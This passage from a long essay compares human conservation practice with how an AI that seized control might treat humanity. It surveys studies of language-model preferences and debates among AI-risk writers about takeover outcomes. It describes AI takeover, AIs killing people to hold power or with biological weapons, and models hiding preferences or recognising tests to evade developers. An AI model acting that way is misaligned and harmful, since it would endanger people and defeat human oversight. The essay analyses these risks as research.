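| Most Egyptian Nubians | Letters, later protests | A promise in the 2014 constitution, not kept | A reservoir | Moved |
| Nubians who stayed at Wadi Halfa | Refused to leave | Little | The same reservoir | Stayed; town rebuilt higher up |
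| Kawahiva | Avoid outsiders | Funai and the courts | Loggers and land-grabbers | In place, boundaries being marked |
| Awá in Arariboia | Avoided outsiders until November 2026 | Funai and Guajajara patrols | Loggers, hunters and ranchers | In place, under pressure |
| Sentinelese | Arrows | Indian law | Almost none | In place |
| Shompen | Mostly avoid outsiders | The same Indian law | A port and a town | In place, project approved |

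The Nubians could write to ministers in Arabic, but this didn't help them much, and they still lost their land. The people who stayed at Wadi Halfa did better by refusing to move, though they lived in shacks for years. No Kawahiva can write to ministers in Portuguese, and isolated peoples in Brazil depend on others to speak for them, including Funai's field staff and Indigenous organisations. One of these organisations brought the case in which a Supreme Court judge ordered restrictions on all land where isolated groups live.

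The demand for land seems to matter more than either speech or law. People keep a place as it is when they have little other use for it, or when someone with enough power makes them. The Sentinelese and the Shompen have the same government and legal protection, and the main difference is what outsiders could build on their islands. Six cases that weren't picked at random can't settle this, but the pattern is consistent with what happens to mangroves and marshes.

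An Earth left alone by an AI would resemble the Kawahiva's forest more than North Sentinel, because the AI's industry could use the planet. Brazil's courts can order the government to act, and Funai can send police after loggers. After an AI takeover, humans would have no court with power over the AI, and if they had an ally at all, it would probably have to be another AI.

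## Tests on language models: do they hold preferences about preserving humans and other species

Whether any future AI systems would side with humans depends on what those systems prefer. Researchers can't test them yet, but they have tried to measure the preferences of current language models. As in the surveys about pandas and frogs, they ask for many choices and then work out a scale of value that would explain them.

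### From choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and five proprietary language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The team asked most questions ten times and in both orders. Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs would have been expensive, so a program kept picking the pairs whose ranking was least clear.

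They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for wavering. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.0, y has an average of 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 69% of the time. A computer searches for the values that best match all the answers.

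Such values matched the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems of their own as they get larger.

To compare goods, the team asked about different quantities of each and fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of units. If two goods have the same slope a, one unit of the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

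The formula behind these rates can turn a small preference into a large ratio. If the gap between b₁ and b₂ is 0.23, one unit of the first good is worth about 1.3 units of the second when the slope is 1, and ten units when the slope is 0.1. A rate of ten to one can therefore reflect either a strong preference between nationalities or a very weak preference for more people living. The shoppers in Atlanta offered almost as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so even a slight preference between ducks and geese would have produced extreme exchange rates.

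Animal species were among the goods, but the paper's text doesn't give exchange rates for individual species. In a later version, the team mentions in passing that some rates favour AIs over animals. Even a complete list would only show how many goats a model treats as equal to a person, not whether it places any value on a frozen goat.

### How far the answers move

When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter regardless of the options' order. GPT-4o leaned towards "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they aren't allowed to state it. They averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and their scale then predicted new choices better. Averaging is a reasonable fix for order, but the wording of the instructions can also affect the result. *Bouba Beats Kiki,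 and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which also examined the effect of alphabetical order, found that switching between instructions that seemed essentially identical could change which option won.

Allowing a neutral answer makes a much larger difference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and got a ranking of countries, as Mazeika's team had. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers 24 models that could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they preferred. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral.

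The neutral answer may be no more accurate than the forced choice. Developers have good reason to train a chat model to treat all lives as equal, and the model could learn to do that when asked directly while still having a slight preference. A slight preference is exaggerated when a test forces a choice and hidden when it offers a neutral option.

The results also depend on how the questions are worded. The original questions mentioned the people who would be saved but not what happened to the others. When a commenter reran part of the experiment with the released code and added that the others would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The study's lead author replied that the questions were meant to compare two pieces of news, so adding deaths changed what the model was comparing. He also said that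 rates were much closer to one when models could reason before answering.

Mazeika and colleagues had also checked for wording effects. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs. For both GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is compatible with the commenter's rerun, in which Nigerian lives still came first, Japanese lives second and American lives third, while the gaps shrank. Rankings seem more stable than ratios. But the argument about a weak preference depends on ratios, because it concerns how much an AI would give up for humans, not just whether it ranks them above other things.

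The blogger Arctotherium repeated the exercise on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* and found only one that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. The method was similar, so the same doubts apply.

### Whether better outcomes win more often

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a stricter test. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For a rare frog, for example, the versions might range from the loss of its last pond to a full recovery. They had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with consistent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

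Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the ladders kept their order against a given statement. Scores ranged from 10.1%, for a model without the usual training after its first phase, to 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. These scores are well above chance, since a ladder whose seven win rates were all different and in random order would keep its order about once in 5,040 tries. Most failures were small dips in win rates that otherwise rose. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

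Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more consistent, which contradicts the earlier study. The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better than the largest, with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's results at every size.

Outcomes about life and species were the most consistent of the 12 categories, averaging 68% without reasoning and 89% with it, compared with 38% and 39% for personal freedom. This suggests researchers could get usable answers about conservation. However, a ladder passes as long as its win rate never falls, so even a completely flat one passes. A model that always chose the frog, however badly the frog was doing, would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had notably flat curves overall. Flat curves would be a bad sign for humans in an AI's care, since an AI that valued a species equally at every rung would have no reason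 to keep it at the top one.

### Rabbits, sheep and chimpanzees

Studies of how models treat animals have had mixed results. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist, meaning that they treat a being worse because of its species, but judged only 34% to be morally wrong.

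The models' judgments varied with the animal and its use. They condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits and 27% of those about sheep, and objected to fur (49%) more than to meat (28%). The team also asked four models to continue openings such as "Killing a pig". These models complied with 59.4% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

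This looks like the human bias towards appealing species, but it may only reflect Western custom. Dogs and dolphins are both popular and rarely eaten in the West, so the prompts can't separate the two explanations. Sheep are not repulsive, yet the models' answers showed the least objection to using them. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest varying cuteness separately from other traits. None of the studies cited here does that or asks a model to choose between a panda and a pond snail.

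The same team asked seven models which of two sinking boats to save. The models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults had shown in earlier research. In other questions, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. When both had the same mental capacity, people still favoured the human, but every model chose the midpoint of the scale. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacity, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee.

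A rule that favours more capable minds benefits humans only while they are the most capable. An AI that applied the same rule to itself might rank humans below itself, as these models rank pigs below humans. But the researchers warn that the models may have given mental capacity so much weight because the questions drew attention to it.

### A test that would offer storage and habitat

The argument is about whether an AI would keep a living population or only an archive, a sample or a simulation of it, and none of the studies cited here gives a model that choice. A test that did so would be fairly easy to build, with one version about an animal species and one about people.

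| Option | For a pond snail | For humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left in place | A protected pond | An Earth left alone |
| Alive under management | A captive population | A small managed population |
| Simulation | Simulated snails | Uploads that an AI runs |
| Stored sample or scan | Frozen cells | Brain scans that nobody runs |
| Record | A genome file | Genetic data |
| Nothing | The snail dies out | Humanity dies out |

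The model would have a budget of 100 units and a task that needed them, such as building a data centre, so any units it spent on snails would slow its work. The researchers would vary the units each option required independently, so that the pond would take far more than the freezer in some questions and the same or less in others.

Two switching points would be enough for a rough estimate. Suppose the model is indifferent between a pond at 8 units and frozen cells at 1, and between frozen cells at 4 units and nothing. Under the earlier rule, w × V − c, the frozen cells are worth 4 units and the pond is worth 11. The model therefore values a frozen snail at about 36% of a wild one, and would spend at most 11% of its budget on snails. Unlike exchange rates between lives, these estimates would separate how much the model cares from what satisfies it.

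The tests would have to include very small shares of an AI's resources, since Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of them. A model might treat a millionth and a billionth as the same, so the researchers should first check that it reliably prefers to give up the smaller share.

These tests would also need controls for the problems in the earlier studies. Each question should appear in both orders, with and without a neutral answer, and should state what happens under every option the model rejects. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) has examples of rewording that these tests could use, including a change in how a question describes people being saved. Some questions should use invented species, so that the model can't repeat text about pandas from its training data, and should vary an animal's appeal while keeping everything else fixed. Others should include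 the option of preserving something worthless, such as a file of random numbers, to check whether the model chooses any option containing the word "preserve".

Two further variations would connect the test to the human record. In half the questions the pond would already be poisoned, to show whether the model would keep snails elsewhere as a substitute for protecting the pond or only as a last resort. In some runs, instead of being asked about snails, the model would plan a building site using documents that mention a rare snail there. Comparing those runs with the direct questions would show how often the model fails to act on a preference because nobody raises the subject.

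### Paying for the answer

Choices about the snail could involve real money. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a way to find out what an AI wants by making it real offers. The developer looks for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. The developer makes every promised payment, even in experiments, so that the AI has a reason to believe the offers.

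A small trial with Claude Opus 4.6 had limited success. In one of two runs, the model denied having preferences of this kind and refused to choose. In the other, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, plus $5 for completing the task. The experimenter made the donation. The same procedure could offer a model a choice between $50 for a group that protects ponds and $50 for one that freezes cells.

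A test of a model's preferences about preserving humans would have to use hypothetical choices, because nobody can honour a choice about the fate of humanity. Redwood Research describes a similar difficulty with an AI that wants its developers to store its weights permanently. The developers will either store the weights or not, so they can't honestly offer different outcomes in different trials.

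A chat model would probably choose to leave the Earth alone, but this would be only weak evidence of its preferences, because developers can train a model to give such answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model, made by Meta, on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training could presumably move a model's answers about humans just as far in the other direction. If a model preferred stored brain scans despite its training, that would be stronger evidence. Its answers about snails might also be more informative, since developers have less reason to train it on them.

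### From a chat model to an AI in control

A stated preference also has to predict what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the item with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This links one kind of answer to another, but the choices were hypothetical, so it doesn't test what the models would do.

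Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that reasoning models may also recognise a test and adjust their answers. Redwood Research adds that an AI might hide a preference if it expected developers to disapprove or to trust it less. After an AI takeover, the AI would no longer have that reason to hide its preferences, humans would no longer train it, and it would have options that no questionnaire had described.

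The models in these studies also differ from the AI in the argument, which seizes control. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models tended to rank outcomes lower the more coercive power those outcomes gave an AI, though there were exceptions. If a descendant of one of these models seized control anyway, either its preferences would have changed since the test or the test would have failed to measure them. Either way, there would be little reason to trust the earlier answers about keeping humans.

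## How writers on AI risk use the human record, and where the comparison breaks

Tests on current models provide little evidence about how an AI in control would treat humans, so writers on AI risk argue mostly from how humans have treated other species. Humans are the only known species with power over most others, and their record is mixed enough to support opposite conclusions.

### The hopeful reading

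In an online exchange with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, Paul Christiano argued that an AI might spare humans out of a small amount of kindness. By kindness he means caring whether the weaker agents that happen to exist get what they want. He wrote that people don't only like the look of cows but also care a little about what cows want, and that when people kill cows, it is because they gain something significant by it. He thinks humanity spends well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weaker agents. Since he guessed that an AI would gain at most a billionth of its resources by killing humans, it could be a thousand times less kind than people are and still spare them.

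One objection is that humans are a single example, and their kindness may be an accident of evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, listed about ten features of human history that might explain it, such as the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict other people, and religion. Christiano replied that the list supports his side, because if ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, other kinds of mind will probably have some sources of kindness too. Language models learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind. He also thought that such a small amount of kindness would hinder an AI too little for training to remove it.

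Christiano took one counter-argument more seriously. Evolution mostly shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, which might eventually remove its kindness. Christiano thought this would happen only if being kind were a disadvantage in training. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

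Nobody has measured Christiano's millionth. The nearest figure is the share of world output spent on nature reserves in 2000, which was about two hundred times as large. But reserves protect species and landscapes, and a reader of the exchange pointed out that people do a lot for endangered species while doing almost nothing for what the individual animals want. The trappers who caught the last wild condors were saving the species, though the condors would presumably have preferred to be left alone. Conservation is therefore better evidence that people want species to exist, which a captive herd can satisfy, than that people are kind in Christiano's sense. Evidence for kindness would have to come from things like animal welfare laws and shelters for stray dogs, and factory farming counts heavily against it.

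*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 online essay, draws on conservation more directly. It argues that now that people care about preservation, the species still in danger are the ones that are hard to save. People may not notice the harm they are doing, may fail to coordinate, or may have to put up with damage the species does. A superintelligent AI would have much less trouble with any of this, and humans would need only a tiny share of its resources. The essay therefore concludes that humanity would survive and live well, but with almost none of the universe and no prospect of getting more. This assumes that the AI is at least slightly on humanity's side, much as humans would probably be towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if protecting it took few resources and posed no risk.

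The claim about costly species fits the vaquita and the bustard. It is less convincing for plants that are extinct in the wild, since seed banks hold few of them even though most probably have seeds that would store well. Treating the effort of noticing these plants as a cost would make the claim hard to test, because any neglected species would then count as costly.

The outcome in the essay seems less fragile than one commenter suggested. The commenter said humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would get real power if it valued them slightly more. But if the estimates of what an AI would give up by keeping the Earth are right, an AI that gave humans a weight of one hundred-millionth could already have reason to keep it, and one that gave them ten thousand times that weight would still have almost everything else for itself.

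### The bleak reading

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly expect an AI to end up with strange desires and no wish to preserve anything. Their argument about conservation is a fallback, in case an AI did acquire something like the human wish to protect nature. The book's website describes that wish as spotty. People rally to save pandas while the giant earwig dies out almost unnoticed, and many would be glad if malaria-carrying mosquitoes went extinct.

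They also think people would change some of the species they kept. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the flesh. With good enough technology, people might engineer the larvae to numb the host, or the flies to use plants instead. An AI might feel the same way about some human states of mind, and breed people who never felt lonely or who had no music.

Conservationists mostly try to keep captive animals like their wild relatives, by slowing genetic change and teaching them wild behaviour. People reshape animals mainly for purposes other than conservation, as they have with dogs and dairy cows. But Yudkowsky and Soares ask what people would do at the limits of technology, when ending an animal's agony might take only a small edit. Conservationists have hardly faced that choice yet, so the record can't settle the question.

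Soares, posting as So8res, gave a shorter version of this view in a reply to Greenblatt. He said a rogue superintelligence would at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. He expects any weak preference it has about humans to come out distorted, so existing people probably wouldn't satisfy it best.

An AI might also value humans as relics. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such an AI could preserve human brains in amber, or keep a file recording how people's atoms were arranged, and might occasionally run a few copies. In the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living, the AI's probes meet aliens far out in space, who buy a copy of the records and run the humans in a zoo. They don't consider this a happy outcome.

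In the "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival. The AIs also create human-like creatures that spend their days approving of everything the AIs do. AI 2027 says these creatures are to humans what corgis are to wolves. The ending therefore combines a frozen zoo with a captive population bred to its keepers' taste. It illustrates the bleak reading but adds no evidence for it, because it is a story that Kokotajlo and colleagues found plausible.

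### Arnault's $77 and the national parks

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is large, as some people expect. He points out that Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth about $170 billion, won't send you $77 just because he is rich. That $77 is the same share of Arnault's fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light, about 4.5 ten-billionths.

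Yudkowsky insisted that this was a narrow point. Arnault could easily afford anything that costs $77, so what matters is whether he wants it. Yudkowsky added that an AI that did want to keep humans wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all humans together use about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, or about 200,000 times less than the light that falls on the Earth. Growing food would take a good deal more energy, but the gap is large enough that an AI with an extremely weak preference for humans might keep them in a shelter rather than leave them a planet.

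Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example because he does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, about 0.06% of his fortune, though very little of it goes to any particular stranger. Another objected that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have. In that reader's version, you own a company that earns you $77 a year, and Arnault takes it over and makes it earn billions. You then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve, and he would probably agree.

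In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the essayist Gwern imagined people begging GPT-100, a distant successor of today's models, to spare the Earth. GPT-100 replies that if it gave humans an Earth, all the GPT-99s and GPT-98s would want one too. It also calls humans hypocrites because they never set aside Africa for the wild primates and made national parks only from small pieces of low-value land, mostly for their own enjoyment and when it didn't cost too much. GPT-100 would rather simulate humans for research, which would take far fewer resources, and reset them to 1999.

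Another commenter answered that the Earth is a scrap too, since its share of the solar system's planetary mass is probably no larger than the share of land that people have given to national parks. The Earth's share is much smaller, at about 0.2%. According to *How Space Exploration Can Teach Us to Preserve All Life on Earth*, protected areas of all kinds covered 14.7% of the world's land some years before 2020. Many of those areas aren't national parks, but even if parks made up only a tenth of the protected land, their share would still be more than six times the Earth's.

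A third commenter objected that land should be valued by what it could produce. This supports Gwern's view, at least at first. When an AI takes over, every mine, factory and power station it can use is on or near Earth, and it can't use Jupiter's mass until it has equipment there. Protecting the whole Earth at that stage would be like turning a city centre into a park. Once the AI's industry had moved elsewhere, the Earth would be more like the scraps of land that people do protect. North Sentinel and Great Nicobar fit Gwern's view, since outsiders left only North Sentinel alone, the island they had no use for.

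Wei Dai, another commenter, worried about outcomes worse than death. If a trillionth of an AI's preferences could be kind, he asked, why couldn't another trillionth be for enjoying power over others or an enemy's suffering? Christiano answered that he had been writing about AIs that were almost indifferent to humans, not spiteful ones. But people have sometimes preserved animals for purposes that harmed them, as when Chinese emperors kept Père David's deer to hunt.

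### Greenblatt's estimates

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He doesn't count it as takeover if the AIs buy their power from humans and largely keep their side of the bargain. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their wishes, or alters them without their consent until they are effectively someone else. His estimate of deaths therefore already includes much of what the bleak writers expect.

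He starts with the AIs' industry, which would kill everyone unless the AIs had some motive to prevent it. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive and about a 20% chance that a small one wouldn't be enough, which gives roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive. That and the possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly improve the odds a little, leaving a 15% chance of extinction from industry. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill or remake people and about 5% for the takeover itself. In the other 75% of cases he expects around 35% of people to die, mostly in the takeover or from industry, which brings expected deaths to about half of all people.

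Greenblatt describes the essay as low-effort notes. His result depends heavily on the 85% chance he gives that an AI would care about humans at least a little. One commenter shared many of his intuitions but couldn't go above 10–15%. Using 15% instead lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68% to 12%. Most of the commenter's figure came from possible dealings with aliens, and only 1% from preferences that the AI picked up in training. The commenter reasoned that if developers managed to make an AI care about humans in the right way, their training would probably have been good enough to prevent a takeover too. If they only partly succeeded, the AI might be content with crude simulated humans that praised it all day.

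The first part of that reasoning seems too strong. India's government wants the great Indian bustard to survive but has let power lines cross its habitat. Similarly, an AI could care a little about humans and still seize power from them. The second part, about the crude simulations, is harder to answer. The theory left the same problem open, since V measures what satisfies the AI and not what is good for the people.

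In his 85% estimate, Greenblatt counts two motives an AI might have for keeping humans alive: its own preferences, and compensation from others who care about humans, such as aliens it might meet. The human record of seed banks and zoos is relevant to the first motive but doesn't show how likely the second is.

### Humans can object

The fourth claim in the argument was that an AI with a weak preference for humans would choose as people do. One reason to doubt this is that humans, unlike condors, could tell their keeper what they want. They could use any language the AI had learned, and it could ask all of them with very little effort.

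Christiano argues that most people who tried to help a weaker species, and found that it hated their plan, would try another plan. They wouldn't need a deep theory of what was good for the species to do that, and respecting others usually includes letting them run their own lives. He thinks an AI with that sort of concern would at least notice that humans didn't want to die.

Soares thinks there are too many ways to satisfy people's wishes and still ruin the people. An AI might grant everyone's wishes in a way that leaves only the most careful people unharmed. It would have to decide what a baby's preferences require, and whether the baby should grow up. People might also agree to a long series of small changes and end up as something they would have refused to become. He suspects that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it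 what it asked for. By the end of the exchange he had moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them, though he was speaking of odds of at least 1 in 1,000.

If an AI cares about what people want, their ability to object makes it more likely to leave Earth alone, because most of them would probably ask for that. If Soares is right, the AI is more likely to keep a population of living people and gradually change them, which is closer to captive breeding. Neither argument applies to an AI that only wants humans to exist. Such an AI could ignore their objections, much as Egypt's Nubians wrote letters to ministers about their villages and a reservoir still flooded the villages.

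### Visitors, breeders and other users

Much of ex situ conservation exists to serve breeders and zoo visitors, so people spend more on it than they would out of concern for the species alone. An AI in control of the world would have no such customers. This makes human extinction more likely than the record suggests. It also makes a small managed population of humans less likely, because zoos keep small groups of large animals partly for visitors.

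*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same difference. Farm animals suffer because people want their meat and eggs, and conquerors mistreated the people they ruled because they wanted their labour. The paper argues that an advanced AI would want nothing like this from humans, so it would have no reason to treat them badly.

But an AI might find other uses for humans. Gwern's GPT-100 wanted them for research, and the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's example wanted a record of its past. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared humanity to an inherited art object that its owner keeps for about a dollar a year in case a buyer turns up. Stored data and an occasional simulation would be enough for any of these purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that humans would be the most interesting minds an AI could study, since it could build others. An AI that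 kept humans for their usefulness would therefore most likely keep them as stored data.

### What the land is worth

Protecting habitat can take a noticeable share of someone's income, whereas the Earth would be a tiny part of the resources an AI could reach. If the guesses about how much an AI would give up by sparing the Earth are anywhere near right, this difference is probably the best argument for hoping that it would keep humans.

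The GPT-99s' complaint is a good reply. Suppose an AI devotes a ten-thousandth of its resources to a million groups whose claims are like humanity's. If it divides them equally, each group gets a ten-billionth of the AI's resources, a smaller fraction than the Earth receives of the Sun's light. Under the Noah's Ark model, however, the AI should not divide them equally. Humans also have a stronger claim than most possible beneficiaries, because they already exist, so the AI has to do something about them, and because it would never have existed without them.

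Another commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that prices would change as the AI's industry grew. Air and food are easy to get on an intact planet, but they would be complicated manufactured goods in an economy that is taking the Earth apart. An AI willing to pay one dollar for your survival might have let you live on the old Earth, yet refuse to build you a habitat in space. The low cost of land therefore makes an untouched Earth more likely only if the AI decides early to spare it. If it decides late, humans are more likely to end up in storage or extinct.

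### The first month

Even the short delay that Greenblatt expects, probably less than a month, could be too much for an impatient AI.

Suppose an AI discounts the future by 5% a year, as a human investor might. If sparing people delayed everything it hoped to gain by a month, it would lose about 0.4% of the value. An AI willing to spend only a ten-thousandth of its resources on humans would refuse, because the loss is about forty times that limit. Even a one-day delay would be slightly too much. It would accept a month's delay only if it discounted the future by less than about 0.12% a year.

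Storage is a natural choice for an AI in a hurry. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggested that the option requiring the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone quickly, then upload or rebuild them when it was more convenient. An AI willing to use even fewer resources could skip the scanning and restart humanity much later from genetic data, with AIs pretending to be human for the first generation and Internet archives supplying the culture. Humanity would have a future, but everyone alive today would be dead. Scanning eight billion people would also take time, so an AI in a greater hurry might scan only a sample, as Ángel Kato sampled the maize of Morelos.

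Greenblatt answers that impatient AIs are less likely to take over. Much of what they wanted would have lost its value to them by the time they won, and they would be more willing than patient AIs to accept a deal with humans. That makes this outcome less likely, but it doesn't help if several patient AIs are racing each other and each falls behind by waiting.

### Humans as a threat

Unlike pond snails, which can't take back their pond, people might sabotage an AI's power supply or build a rival to it. They would be most dangerous during a takeover and soon afterwards, before the AI was secure. Greenblatt thinks an AI might kill most people at that stage to improve its chance of winning or of holding on to power. He thinks a weaker AI is more likely to do this, since a very powerful one could win without it. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might spare people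 because it needed some of them as allies for a while.

An AI might have to defeat humans before it could act on a weak preference for keeping them, and that conflict would make extinction more likely. Conservationists may shoot a dangerous tiger, but they don't have to defeat tigers as a species before they can protect them.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a large enough advantage could guard against anything humans might do later with few resources. It might only need to stop them from building another AI, and most people could accept that. An AI less confident in its advantage might keep people few and closely watched, or keep only their data, much as governments did with smallpox.

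### One decision-maker or many

Protecting a species usually requires many people to agree, but a single AI in control of everything could leave the Earth alone if it preferred to, without anyone else's agreement. Such an AI is therefore more likely to leave the Earth alone than human behaviour suggests.

But having many decision-makers also protects species. When the deer died out in China, an English duke had some, and when Syria's gene bank became unreachable, Norway had the seed. The National Audubon Society could take the US government to court over the condors, even though it lost. If a single AI were in charge and didn't care or made a mistake, nobody else could step in. Such a world is therefore more likely than human society to end in either extreme, an Earth left alone or extinction.

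If several AIs shared power, at least one might care about humans, but Greenblatt points out that this wouldn't necessarily save the Earth. Any AIs that wanted to expand quickly would do so unless the others made an agreement with them or fought them. An AI that cared about humans but couldn't protect the planet could still shelter some people in its own territory or copy their brains before the oceans boiled. Competition among AIs therefore makes it more likely that humans would be kept as a small managed population or in storage. This is the closest parallel to real zoos, whose keepers often can't control what happens to the habitat.

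### Better storage

One of the main reasons conservationists treat frozen cells as a backup is that people can't yet bring back a species from them alone. An AI might be able to restore a person from a brain scan with nothing missing, or believe that it could. It would then see less difference between people living on Earth and people stored in a file, and even a small saving in resources could lead it to choose storage. Of the ways an AI would differ from human keepers, this one increases the likelihood of storage the most.

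Better technology would help living people too, and an AI could probably run its industry with less damage to the Earth. But keeping a planet for people would always take more resources than storing a file.

The people concerned might see a much larger difference between staying alive and being stored than the AI did. Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. They would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and ran a copy later. In the comments on the 2025 essay, one person said he didn't care whether someone very like him existed after his own first-person experience had ended. He would regard such a copy as like a twin. An AI that consulted people would find that many refused storage, however good it was.

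An AI that could restore people might never try to, just as humans have not yet tried to reintroduce many of the species that survive only in their care.
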